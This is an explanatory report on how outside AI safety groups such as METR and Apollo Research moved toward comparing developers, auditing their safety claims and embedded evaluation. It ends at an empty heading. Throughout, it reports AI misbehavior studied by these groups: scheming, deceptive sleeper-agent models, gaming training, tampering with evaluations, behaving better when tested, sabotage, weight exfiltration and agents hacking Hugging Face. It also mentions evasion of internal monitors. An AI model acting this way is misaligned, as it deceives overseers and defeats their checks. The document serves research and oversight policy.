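# How outside AI safety organizations turned to comparing developers and auditing their claims

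## Who are the outside safety organizations, and what did AI companies start doing themselves?

Outside AI safety organizations are groups, mostly nonprofits and a few companies, that work on the dangers of advanced AI and that no AI developer owns or governs. In their early years, many did basic safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for signs of deception and trying to work out what happens inside a neural network. AI companies have since built their own teams for this research. Many outside groups now spend much of their effort on work that a company cannot easily or credibly do itself, such as checking its own safety claims.

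The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, and defines a frontier developer as a company that trains such a model or substantially extends one. A company that only builds someone else's model into its product does not qualify. Because the best models keep improving, a developer that stops improving its own will eventually no longer qualify either.

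### Eight organizations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to judge whether the developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its *Our blog* page, it launched in May 2023 and decided in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It is also building a security tool that monitors AI agents, according to its *About Apollo* page.

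The nonprofit Redwood Research introduced "AI control", the design of safeguards meant to work even when a model is trying to defeat them. It also advises developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes itself as a nonprofit research lab. It builds open tools for understanding how AI models behave and investigates problems such as manipulation and risks to children.

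FAR.AI started in July 2022 as an incubator for safety research. By the end of 2023 it had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 academic papers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), and one of its projects looked for weaknesses in Go-playing programs that beat any human. Its current profile, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, also lists testing for developers before release, public rankings of models' safety, and advice to governments.

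SecureBio is a Boston nonprofit that works against biological threats, and its AI team writes tests of what models know and can do in biology. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests in documents about their models or their risk management.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers manage risk and works on technical standards, including the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, according to its project page on the funding site Manifund.

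The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that wants outside auditing of frontier developers to become effective and universal. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI plans some pilot audits, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly".

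### The early research and the developers' own teams

Much of the early work consisted of dangerous-capability tests. These check whether a model could do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer system or helping someone make a pathogen, if a person wanted it to or if the model itself tried. In December 2023, METR offered bounties for difficult tasks that could be used to test agents that work without supervision.

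Other tests check whether a model will mislead the people it works for. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration in which a language model strategically deceived its users when put under pressure. A demonstration like this shows that the behavior can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model instead of its answers. One reader of Transluce's founding letter described asking Llama, Meta's openly available model, how many times the letter r appears in "berry". It answered zero. Transluce's interface showed that the model's active internal units included clusters related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those units, the model correctly answered two.

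Researchers also deliberately train models to have a fault, such as dishonesty, so that they can study how the fault arises and whether a proposed remedy removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Apollo Research was working on model organisms of scheming in 2024. The idea came partly from inside the AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic argued for it in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* because there was almost no strong evidence yet about AI systems that trick their training process or their operators, and they used the same post to recruit staff.

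Lab entry is when a frontier developer starts, or greatly expands, work that outside groups had been doing. Starting with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let outside organizations test early versions of its models. That October, in an early example of lab entry, OpenAI announced its own team, Preparedness, to test models for dangerous capabilities and attack them to find weaknesses. The team's risk list covered persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

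The companies had far more resources than a nonprofit such as FAR.AI, which had 12 full-time staff in December 2023. In its statement for the British summit, OpenAI said that it planned to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The plan did not cover the Preparedness team's tests.

Anthropic started smaller, with a team of three that Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024 in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024). Its job was to attack the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations and show by experiment how they could fail. The team grew out of the "Sleeper Agents" paper, which trained deceptive models and found that the deception survived safety training. Hubinger had come from MIRI, one of the older outside safety institutes, where he did theoretical research (Filan, 2024, *Evan Hubinger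 on Model Organisms of Misalignment*). Later that year, in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024), he linked the team's work to an internal review requirement in Anthropic's safety policy.

By late 2025 Anthropic was researching many of the same topics as the outside groups. Posts on its *Alignment Science Blog* from that October and November include a test of lie-detection methods on a collection of dishonest model organisms and a report on the risk from the company's deployed models. Another post uses more than 300,000 queries to compare how models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers handle conflicts between values. A developer can therefore measure its rivals' models, but it is not disinterested when it publishes the results.

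### Evaluation, audit and absorption

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model or company by someone other than the developer. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes several, such as its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September 2026.

An audit checks what a developer claims or does against evidence or a standard, usually using information the public cannot see. For example, Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues how much risk its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, a rating based only on published documents is not an audit, though it can be useful.

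In adversarial auditing, the auditor searches for evidence that a claim is false instead of checking only the evidence offered for it. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities.

Absorption happens when developers, consultancies or governments take over an outside group's role, through imitation, hiring, purchase or control of access. Lab entry is one route to it. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By comparison, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered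 buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

### What an outside group adds

A group's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a nonprofit builds a test for some dangerous ability. If nobody else would have built one, the nonprofit can take credit for everything the test reveals. If a developer would have finished a similar test three months later, the nonprofit has provided the warning three months earlier, however good its test is. If the developer already runs the same test, running it again yields little new information about the model, though it may give other people a reason to believe the result.

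Every figure for the group's counterfactual impact is an estimate, because nobody can observe a world without the group. Brundage and colleagues point out that British and American government testers found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can be useful, but weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, because the developers' own tests might have found some of those problems.

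Lab entry also affects the calculation in two directions. Once a developer runs a test well, an outside group gains less by repeating it. But the group may have prompted the developer to start. METR prototyped an approach in which developers scale up their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. Companies have likewise built on Redwood Research's work on AI control. In such cases imitation may be the largest effect a group ever has, even if it leaves the group looking for something else to do. (Whether it actually pushed these groups into new work is a separate question, and the order of events alone cannot answer it.)

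The newer work falls into four kinds. The first is comparing developers, which means applying the same measurement to the models or practices of several companies. SecureBio has a public dashboard that shows how models from nine companies have performed on biology tests over more than three years. The second is auditing developers' claims, as METR does when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

The third, tracking commitments, largely concerns frontier safety policies, in which developers publish their rules for when a model counts as dangerous and what they will do then. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI scored such policies on 65 criteria in July 2025. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat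 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey, and the grades rested largely on public material.

The fourth kind is serving governments. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and SecureBio has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Outside groups still do the older kind of research. Apollo Research studies how scheming arises, and SecureBio has given developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which the developers used to filter the training data of several frontier models.

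### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **May 2023:** Apollo Research launched.
- **September 2023:** METR, then still called ARC Evals, described the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", an early form of frontier safety policy.
- **October 2023:** OpenAI announced its Preparedness team.
- **December 2023:** ARC Evals became METR.
- **January 2024:** Anthropic announced its Alignment Stress-Testing team.
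- **October 2024:** Transluce launched.
- **July 2025:** SaferAI published its ratings of developers' safety policies.
- **October 2025:** METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk.
- **January 2026:** AVERI launched.
- **March 2026:** METR reported vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring.
- **May 2026:** METR published its Frontier Risk Report.
- **July 2026:** Illinois enacted a law that will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes.
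- **August 2026:** METR and Redwood Research staff published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **September 2026:** Leaders of frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models, data and staff, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts.
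- **September 2026:** More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).
- **October 2026:** Anthropic said that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).
- **November 2026:** METR published its findings on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
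- **November 2026:** OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.
- **December 2026:** Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI was due to begin.

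## Why would a developer not do this work on itself?

A frontier developer has more money and computing power than any outside safety organization and knows its own models better, but supporters of outside evaluation give four reasons for having someone else check its safety claims. The developer may have little incentive to look for certain problems. Other people may have no good reason to believe its reports. Rival developers will not show each other their secrets. And some expertise costs less when several companies share it.

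A developer could answer one of these arguments and still face the others. For example, even if it searched hard for problems, outsiders would have no way to know that it had. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes three of these arguments and proposes letting outsiders examine both a model and how its developer trained it.

### Examining a training run

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into a useful assistant or agent by showing it good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the last checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded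 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

A training-run assessment would cover all of post-training, including the earlier checkpoints, the data, the rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo Research wants to use such assessments to detect scheming. It reasons that a scheming model could pass the final tests only if it behaved well whenever its developers could catch it, and if its reasoning were too opaque for testers to work out what it would do in other situations. A half-trained model may be worse at both. For instance, it might write out a plan to game its training, and later training might stop it from writing such plans without removing the goal behind them.

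Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to spot during training, but describes itself as "very uncertain" about this. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge "in the wild", so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. Its proposal is a precaution, and Apollo intends to carry out the assessments itself.

### Weak incentives

Developers already study their training runs, but mainly to fix problems that make a model less capable or less pleasant to use. If a model learns to pass coding exercises by tampering with the tests, the developer has a commercial reason to notice, because the model is not learning to code. A model that schemed competently would cause no such trouble and might look like an excellent product. Apollo Research also has the impression, though it offers no measurements, that the teams working on a model's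 alignment during development are rushed and short of resources, and so are unlikely to search for a problem they don't have to find.

Apollo Research doubts that outside assessments would pay for themselves for developers, for example by catching a broken scoring program a few days sooner. It argues that developers are already better than outsiders at finding the faults that cost them money, and that outsiders are needed for the faults that don't. This argument is consistent, but it makes the assessments hard to sell to the companies that would have to agree to them.

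Even when a company does examine its own models, its commercial interests can affect what it concludes. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

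However, a developer can evidently look for problems, find them and make an expensive decision as a result. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026). The case is consistent with only a modest version of the incentive argument, in which a developer will tend to look less hard for problems that do not threaten its business.

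Reputation and the law can lead a developer to work on more safety problems. A company that expects lawsuits or lost customers after an accident has a reason to find the fault first. This incentive works best when the harm comes soon and people can trace it to the company. It works poorly for harms that appear years later or are too large for the company to pay for, and scheming by an AI model could cause both kinds.

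### Reports that others cannot trust

Suppose a developer does search thoroughly and report honestly. It might want to say, to use Apollo Research's example, that no checkpoint was gaming its training in pursuit of a dangerous goal. The evidence is in training records that the company cannot publish, so everyone else has to take its word for it. An outsider could inspect the records and publish only the conclusion.

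An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Before anyone reports anything, an observer puts the probability that a model is safe at 0.7. The developer calls a model "safe" in 95% of the cases where it is safe and in 60% of the cases where it is not. After hearing "safe" from the developer, the observer should put the probability at

0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.665 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 0.79

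If 300 of 1,000 models are unsafe, the developer and the auditor each call 95% of the 700 safe models "safe". The developer also approves 180 of the unsafe models, while the auditor approves only 30, or 10%. Of the 695 models the auditor approves, 665 are safe, which is about 96%.

The developer's bad news would be more convincing than its good news. If it called its own model "unsafe", the observer's probability that the model is safe would fall from 0.7 to about 0.23. People have good reason to take a company seriously when it announces something that costs it money, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

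The difference between 0.79 and 0.96 comes entirely from the assumption that the developer approves unsafe models six times as often as the auditor does. A careful developer might do as well as the auditor, but observers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a lax one. If they think a company is equally likely to approve 10% or 60% of unsafe models, its "safe" report raises their confidence that a model is safe only to about 0.86, which gives a careful company less credit than it deserves and a lax one more. Brundage and colleagues see this as a danger for the whole industry, because responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims at little expense. An audit would let a careful company prove that it differs from a lax one, which could help it win government contracts, obtain insurance or show a court that it had taken reasonable care.

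Independence alone does not ensure that an auditor approves only 10% of unsafe models. An auditor that sees only what the company chooses to show may miss most of the problems, and one that depends on the company for income may prefer not to find them. If the auditor also approved 60% of unsafe models, its report would be no more informative than the developer's.

An outsider can sometimes check a developer's work without repeating it. In its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce plans to judge how well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). If Transluce finds the tests good, readers will have more reason to trust the results OpenAI publishes from them.

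### Secrets that rivals keep from each other

A frontier developer's most expert and skeptical inspector might be another frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems. A rival has a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them. The larger problem is that no company wants a competitor to see how it makes its models.

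Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer may want to hide, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. They cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor could therefore gain a great deal from a short look at a developer's algorithms. A developer may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding copyright claims over its training data, or submitting one version of a model for testing and selling another.

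Evaluators need much of the same information. They have to know which version of a model they are testing, and they may need a version without safeguards to find out the worst the model can do. Training data can change what a result means. Researchers were impressed when GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams, but the drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many animals drawn in TikZ.

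Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of sets. P<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator requires. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. The evaluator also has private information, P<sub>E</sub>, which may overlap with what the owner requires, R<sub>M</sub>. When both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual.

The evaluator's main secret is its test questions. A developer that sees them may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then stops measuring what it should. For this reason, the evaluators behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Outsiders therefore have an advantage even over an honest developer, which cannot easily test itself on questions it does not know unless it hides them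 from most of its own staff.

#### Three levels of access

Apollo Research distinguishes secrets by how easily they leak. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. Other secrets, such as an algorithmic trick, fit in a sentence or two, and an evaluator who has learned one cannot unlearn it. Developers usually protect these with confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research therefore proposes that evaluators start with limited access and gain more as trust and methods develop.

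At the first level, evaluators test earlier checkpoints but see none of the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of their tests and send back the results, but it is better to let the evaluators question the checkpoints directly so they can follow up on anything odd. The evaluators need to read the model's written reasoning, which competitors could use in bulk to train their own models. Apollo Research says that developers should try the simpler version right away. It has already done some work of this kind. In its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared the model with pre-release checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research* page.

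Access to training data would let evaluators check whether a model that games their tests was rewarded for doing the same in its real training, which checkpoints cannot show. The data might also reveal the cause. Apollo Research worries that developers will be too quick to blame a single bad set of examples, which is fairly easy to fix, rather than a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks, which is harder to fix. This is the most sensitive level of access, because the evaluators would have to understand the training algorithm to interpret the records. To limit the risk, the developer could share only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently, or data from an old training run. It could also search the data on the evaluators' behalf and report the scores.

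The remaining level consists of decision records, which show what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response. For example, a developer might find alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and add training examples with more agreeable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if it is repeated often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide alarming thoughts. Nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much. Apollo Research thinks companies could share decision records more easily than their data, perhaps with some parts blacked out.

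On paper, OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research covered all three levels. OpenAI promised selected checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records", according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Six Apollo Research staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Within three weeks the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and said discussions were continuing. Researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, thought the limits could keep Apollo Research from reaching a definite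 finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Secrecy is a reason to prefer an independent inspector over a rival, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep an independent one out. Apollo Research points to other industries that have managed this problem. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts, and chip factories handle designs from competing clients. Those arrangements took time to build, and relations between AI developers and outside groups are still tense. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. The researchers denied mishandling it, and OpenAI said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

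### Expertise that costs less when shared

Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn, but argues that detecting scheming takes some skills that building models does not. Those skills give a company little edge over its competitors, so one outside group could develop them and use them at several companies.

As another invented example, suppose a detection method costs 6 units to develop and 1 unit to use at each company, and each company that uses it gains 4. A company acting alone would spend 7 to gain 4, so it would not develop the method. Two companies that split the development cost would each spend 4 and break even. With three or more, every company gains. Five companies, for example, would each spend 6 ÷ 5 + 1 = 2.2 and come out 1.8 ahead.

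Apollo Research accepts that pooling "only works if" outside assessments become the norm, and an arrangement with one cooperative developer would not achieve that. Brundage and colleagues also want wide participation, partly because an auditor who works with many companies can pass good practices from one to another. If only the responsible developers take part, they alone bear the costs, and the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

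Getting a third company to join may be hard. Each company has a reason to wait until others have paid for the method and then use it for less. Outsiders also can't develop a good way to assess training runs without seeing some, and developers hesitate to show their runs to people who have no proven method. Apollo Research suggests breaking this deadlock with small pilots. It also points out that its assessments could proceed alongside training, whereas testing a finished model can delay the release.

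The example assumes that a method developed for one company works at the next with little change. Developers know their own systems better than outsiders do, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If adapting and using the method cost 3 at each company instead of 1, five companies would each pay 4.2 to gain 4, and the arrangement would fail.

Pooling also does nothing about weak incentives. Suppose most of the benefit of detecting scheming goes to the public and each company gains only 0.5 units. No company would then pay even the 1 unit it costs to use the method, however many others joined. Someone else would have to pay, or a law would have to require the work. Where companies do gain enough, they could pool their expertise without an independent group, for example through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

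### Which work needs an outsider?

Comparing released models is the work that least needs an outsider, since developers already test their rivals' public models. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for scheming-like behavior in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as well as two OpenAI models, according to dig.watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. Secrecy becomes an obstacle only when a comparison covers unreleased models or internal safeguards. For public models, an outsider is useful because developers have a stake in the result, and because one group can build a test once and run it on every developer's models, which avoids duplicated work.

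All four arguments support independent audits, but more strongly for some claims than for others. A developer's statement that its customers rarely see errors hardly needs an auditor, because customers would notice if it were false. The case for an audit is stronger when the statement is about what happened during training, because the developer may have had little reason to investigate, outsiders cannot see the evidence, and a rival would never get permission to look.

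The main reasons for outsiders to track a developer's commitments are incentives and credibility. A company has little to gain from announcing that it broke a promise, and readers would be right to doubt a glowing report on its own record. Much of the evidence is public, and reading it takes patience more than rare expertise, so a journalist or a university could do the same work. But checking a promise about something inside the company, such as how it monitors its own use of AI, requires an audit.

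Governments most clearly need credible outside evaluations, since a regulator can hardly do its job by relying on the word of the company it regulates. They also benefit from pooled expertise, because one specialist group can advise several agencies about several companies. Secrecy is a weaker reason for a government to hire a nonprofit, because the government can send its own experts, who also don't compete with the developers, and a legislature can give them the right to inspect.

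## Did the organizations change course because AI companies entered their field?

AI companies' entry into the field probably did not cause the change, at least not by crowding the organizations out. METR, Apollo Research and AVERI have all published dated accounts of what they planned to do and why, and none of them cites the companies' entry as a reason for changing course. Instead, they cite tests that had stopped working, demand from customers and governments, access they had previously lacked and, from the summer of 2026, accidents.

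A group's stated reasons for changing course may not be its only ones. A nonprofit that needs both donors and the companies' cooperation has little to gain by announcing that the companies now do its old job better. The timing of the groups' research provides a check. If the companies' entry had caused the change, the groups should have dropped a line of research soon after the companies expanded it and moved to something the companies avoid. With one possible exception, METR and Apollo Research kept their older work and added to it.

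### METR: from testing models to assessing companies

Some people thought METR was an auditor because it had tested GPT-4 and Claude. METR tried to correct them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a forum post from the first half of 2024 that described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did the tests under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

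METR's top priority at the time was "to develop the science of evaluations". It wanted to design test procedures that anyone could run, including governments, other outside groups and "an internal lab team". A developer that adopted METR's tests was doing what METR had hoped for, so it is hard to see developers' entry into the field as a defeat for METR. METR was willing to do more third-party evaluation itself, depending on whether governments would require it, companies would give enough access and METR could hire the right people, and on how well other evaluators did. It did not list competition from developers' own researchers as a factor.

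In January 2025, METR made the case for a different kind of assessment in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It pointed out that a test just before release cannot catch misbehavior during training or internal use, such as a model sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. METR did not yet have a replacement for pre-release testing. Two months later, in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), METR told the US government that it was developing the science of assessing dangerous capabilities and typically tested models before their public release.

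METR announced the replacement, a program of entity-based assessment, in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). These assessments cover a whole company's risk at a given time, including its internal use of AI, instead of one model at release. The plan was to combine them into public reports on whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. METR attributed the expansion to the success of its earlier model testing. It called its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward" in judging whether that model or its near successors could cause a catastrophe, and said this "inspired us to scale risk assessment across the industry".

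Over the following winter, METR added two more areas. Its *Progress Report December* (2026) describes early work on propensity evaluations, which test what a model is likely to do rather than what it can do, and on evaluation tampering, in which a model interferes with its own tests. METR added these areas because, it said, models usually detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Its older methods were also becoming less informative. Models could complete nearly all the tasks in its expanded test suite. Its randomized trial of how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable because some programmers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

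METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after testing internal models at four companies. METR wrote in its *Progress Report March* (2026) that wide access had let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It now thought that periodically assessing a company was much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing a single model at release.

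The organizations continued to test models alongside this work. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the same period, and in November 2026 it published new measurements of public models' ability to do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Apollo Research: an auditor from the start

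Apollo Research set out to be an auditor from the start, and it sketched a case for auditing at its launch in May 2023. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* expanded on that case in November 2023, when OpenAI's Preparedness team was a few weeks old and Anthropic had not yet announced its stress-testing team.

The plan covered tests of the models and audits of their training, their deployment, the developer's security and the institutions in charge. The training audits would have examined data and training design, much like the training-run assessments that Apollo Research proposed in 2026. Apollo Research already gave independence and shared expertise as reasons for using outsiders, and said that outsiders could also compare the safety cultures of several companies. It assumed that regulation would eventually require independent audits, and acknowledged that its strategy might otherwise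 need to change.

Apollo Research did change what it tested, partly because of its own results. It had hoped to support safety arguments of the form "this model is not capable of scheming". By December 2024 it had found that several frontier models were capable of it, and its *18-month update* (2024) concluded that the argument no longer worked in general. Apollo turned to testing how much harm a scheming model could do, such as by sabotaging AI research inside a developer. After that, it planned to test safeguards under the assumption that the model was scheming competently.

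#### The end of its interpretability team

In the same update, Apollo Research came closest of the outside groups to citing AI companies' entry into its field as a factor in its plans. It observed that most interpretability research closely followed the directions frontier developers were pursuing. It thought an organization outside those companies should improve and attack interpretability methods while thinking more independently of the industry, and it wanted to be that organization. The companies' presence was thus a reason for Apollo to stay in the field and try something different. Its team was working on splitting a network's parameters into small, simple subnetworks, whereas the dominant approach looked for features in the network's activity.

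Apollo Research did not stay in interpretability for long. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Lee Sharkey, the cofounder who had led that work, now has a team at Goodfire developing the same family of methods, according to *Lee Sharkey*, his profile on the site of MATS, a research training program. Apollo Research's blog has no post announcing the change, and no posts at all between December 2024 and November 2025.

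Apollo Research's move away from interpretability is the only case where AI companies may have driven a group out of a field by entering it, and the evidence is weak. The work moved to another outside organization, so developers did not simply take it over. Difficulty raising money is at least as plausible an explanation. In December 2024, Apollo was looking for a large funder specifically for interpretability, and its leaders complained that fundraising was taking time away from research and management.

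#### From nonprofit to embedded evaluator

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a possibility it had discussed publicly since 2023. It cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations, which it thought would be hard to meet as a nonprofit, and it expected AI safety to become a large market. If developers had been making Apollo Research redundant, this demand should have been shrinking. Apollo Research had just raised money from investors, so it had a motive to overstate demand, but developers did keep hiring or inviting it to assess their models, including Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

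In its May 2026 update, Apollo Research reported another change, from testing models for scheming to the "Science of Scheming". It wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Tests are now its second priority, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". This is a move toward basic research, whereas one would expect a move toward auditing if AI companies had displaced Apollo from basic research.

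That autumn, on September 29, Apollo Research wrote that it had been taking steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator for a couple of months. It gave some of the same reasons METR had published in January 2025. It added that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, and that the problem behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final model could not have caught it. The next day Apollo Research welcomed the promises of employee-like access that company leaders had made that month. Its pilot at OpenAI, announced in November, also built on earlier joint research with the company, including a study of whether training meant to prevent scheming worked.

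### AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum

AVERI was new and had no earlier research program to change. Brundage cofounded it in 2025 and launched it in January 2026, arguing that companies should not "check their own homework on safety and security". He had argued for third-party audits in earlier work, and thought they made sense even for people who regard AI as an ordinary technology, since electrical products and online payments also came to be inspected by outsiders. In what he described as a rough comparison, he used AI systems to score AI and other technologies, and concluded that AI received far less scrutiny than some technologies that could kill fewer people in a single accident.

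Brundage wrote that AVERI had already changed its plans several times because so much had happened in a year, and many nonprofits and companies were starting and ending projects. But he did not say that frontier developers had taken over anything AVERI wanted to do.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, started at about the same time. METR helped launch it, and AVERI was a founding member. Staff from both contributed to its first standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR had found all three lacking in its early work on GPT-4. Brundage called AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wanted something stricter and more detailed.

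### Groups that moved toward the developers' work

Some outside groups have entered fields where developers are already active. Apollo Research now sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents as they write code. One part blocks an agent's undesirable actions or steers the agent back to its task in real time, and another helps a company analyze what its agents did. Developers have their own monitors, which METR found caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. A group trying to avoid duplicating the companies' work would have had reason to stay out of this field. Apollo Research wants to learn from customers' use of Watcher and publish findings that help developers improve their own systems.

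Goodfire went further by signing an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, under which its interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training. Their results will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns, and it is not leaving interpretability to the developers.

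Transluce does some of each: it still builds its own tools for understanding models, but has also agreed to assess OpenAI's work from inside.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

#### Models that recognize tests

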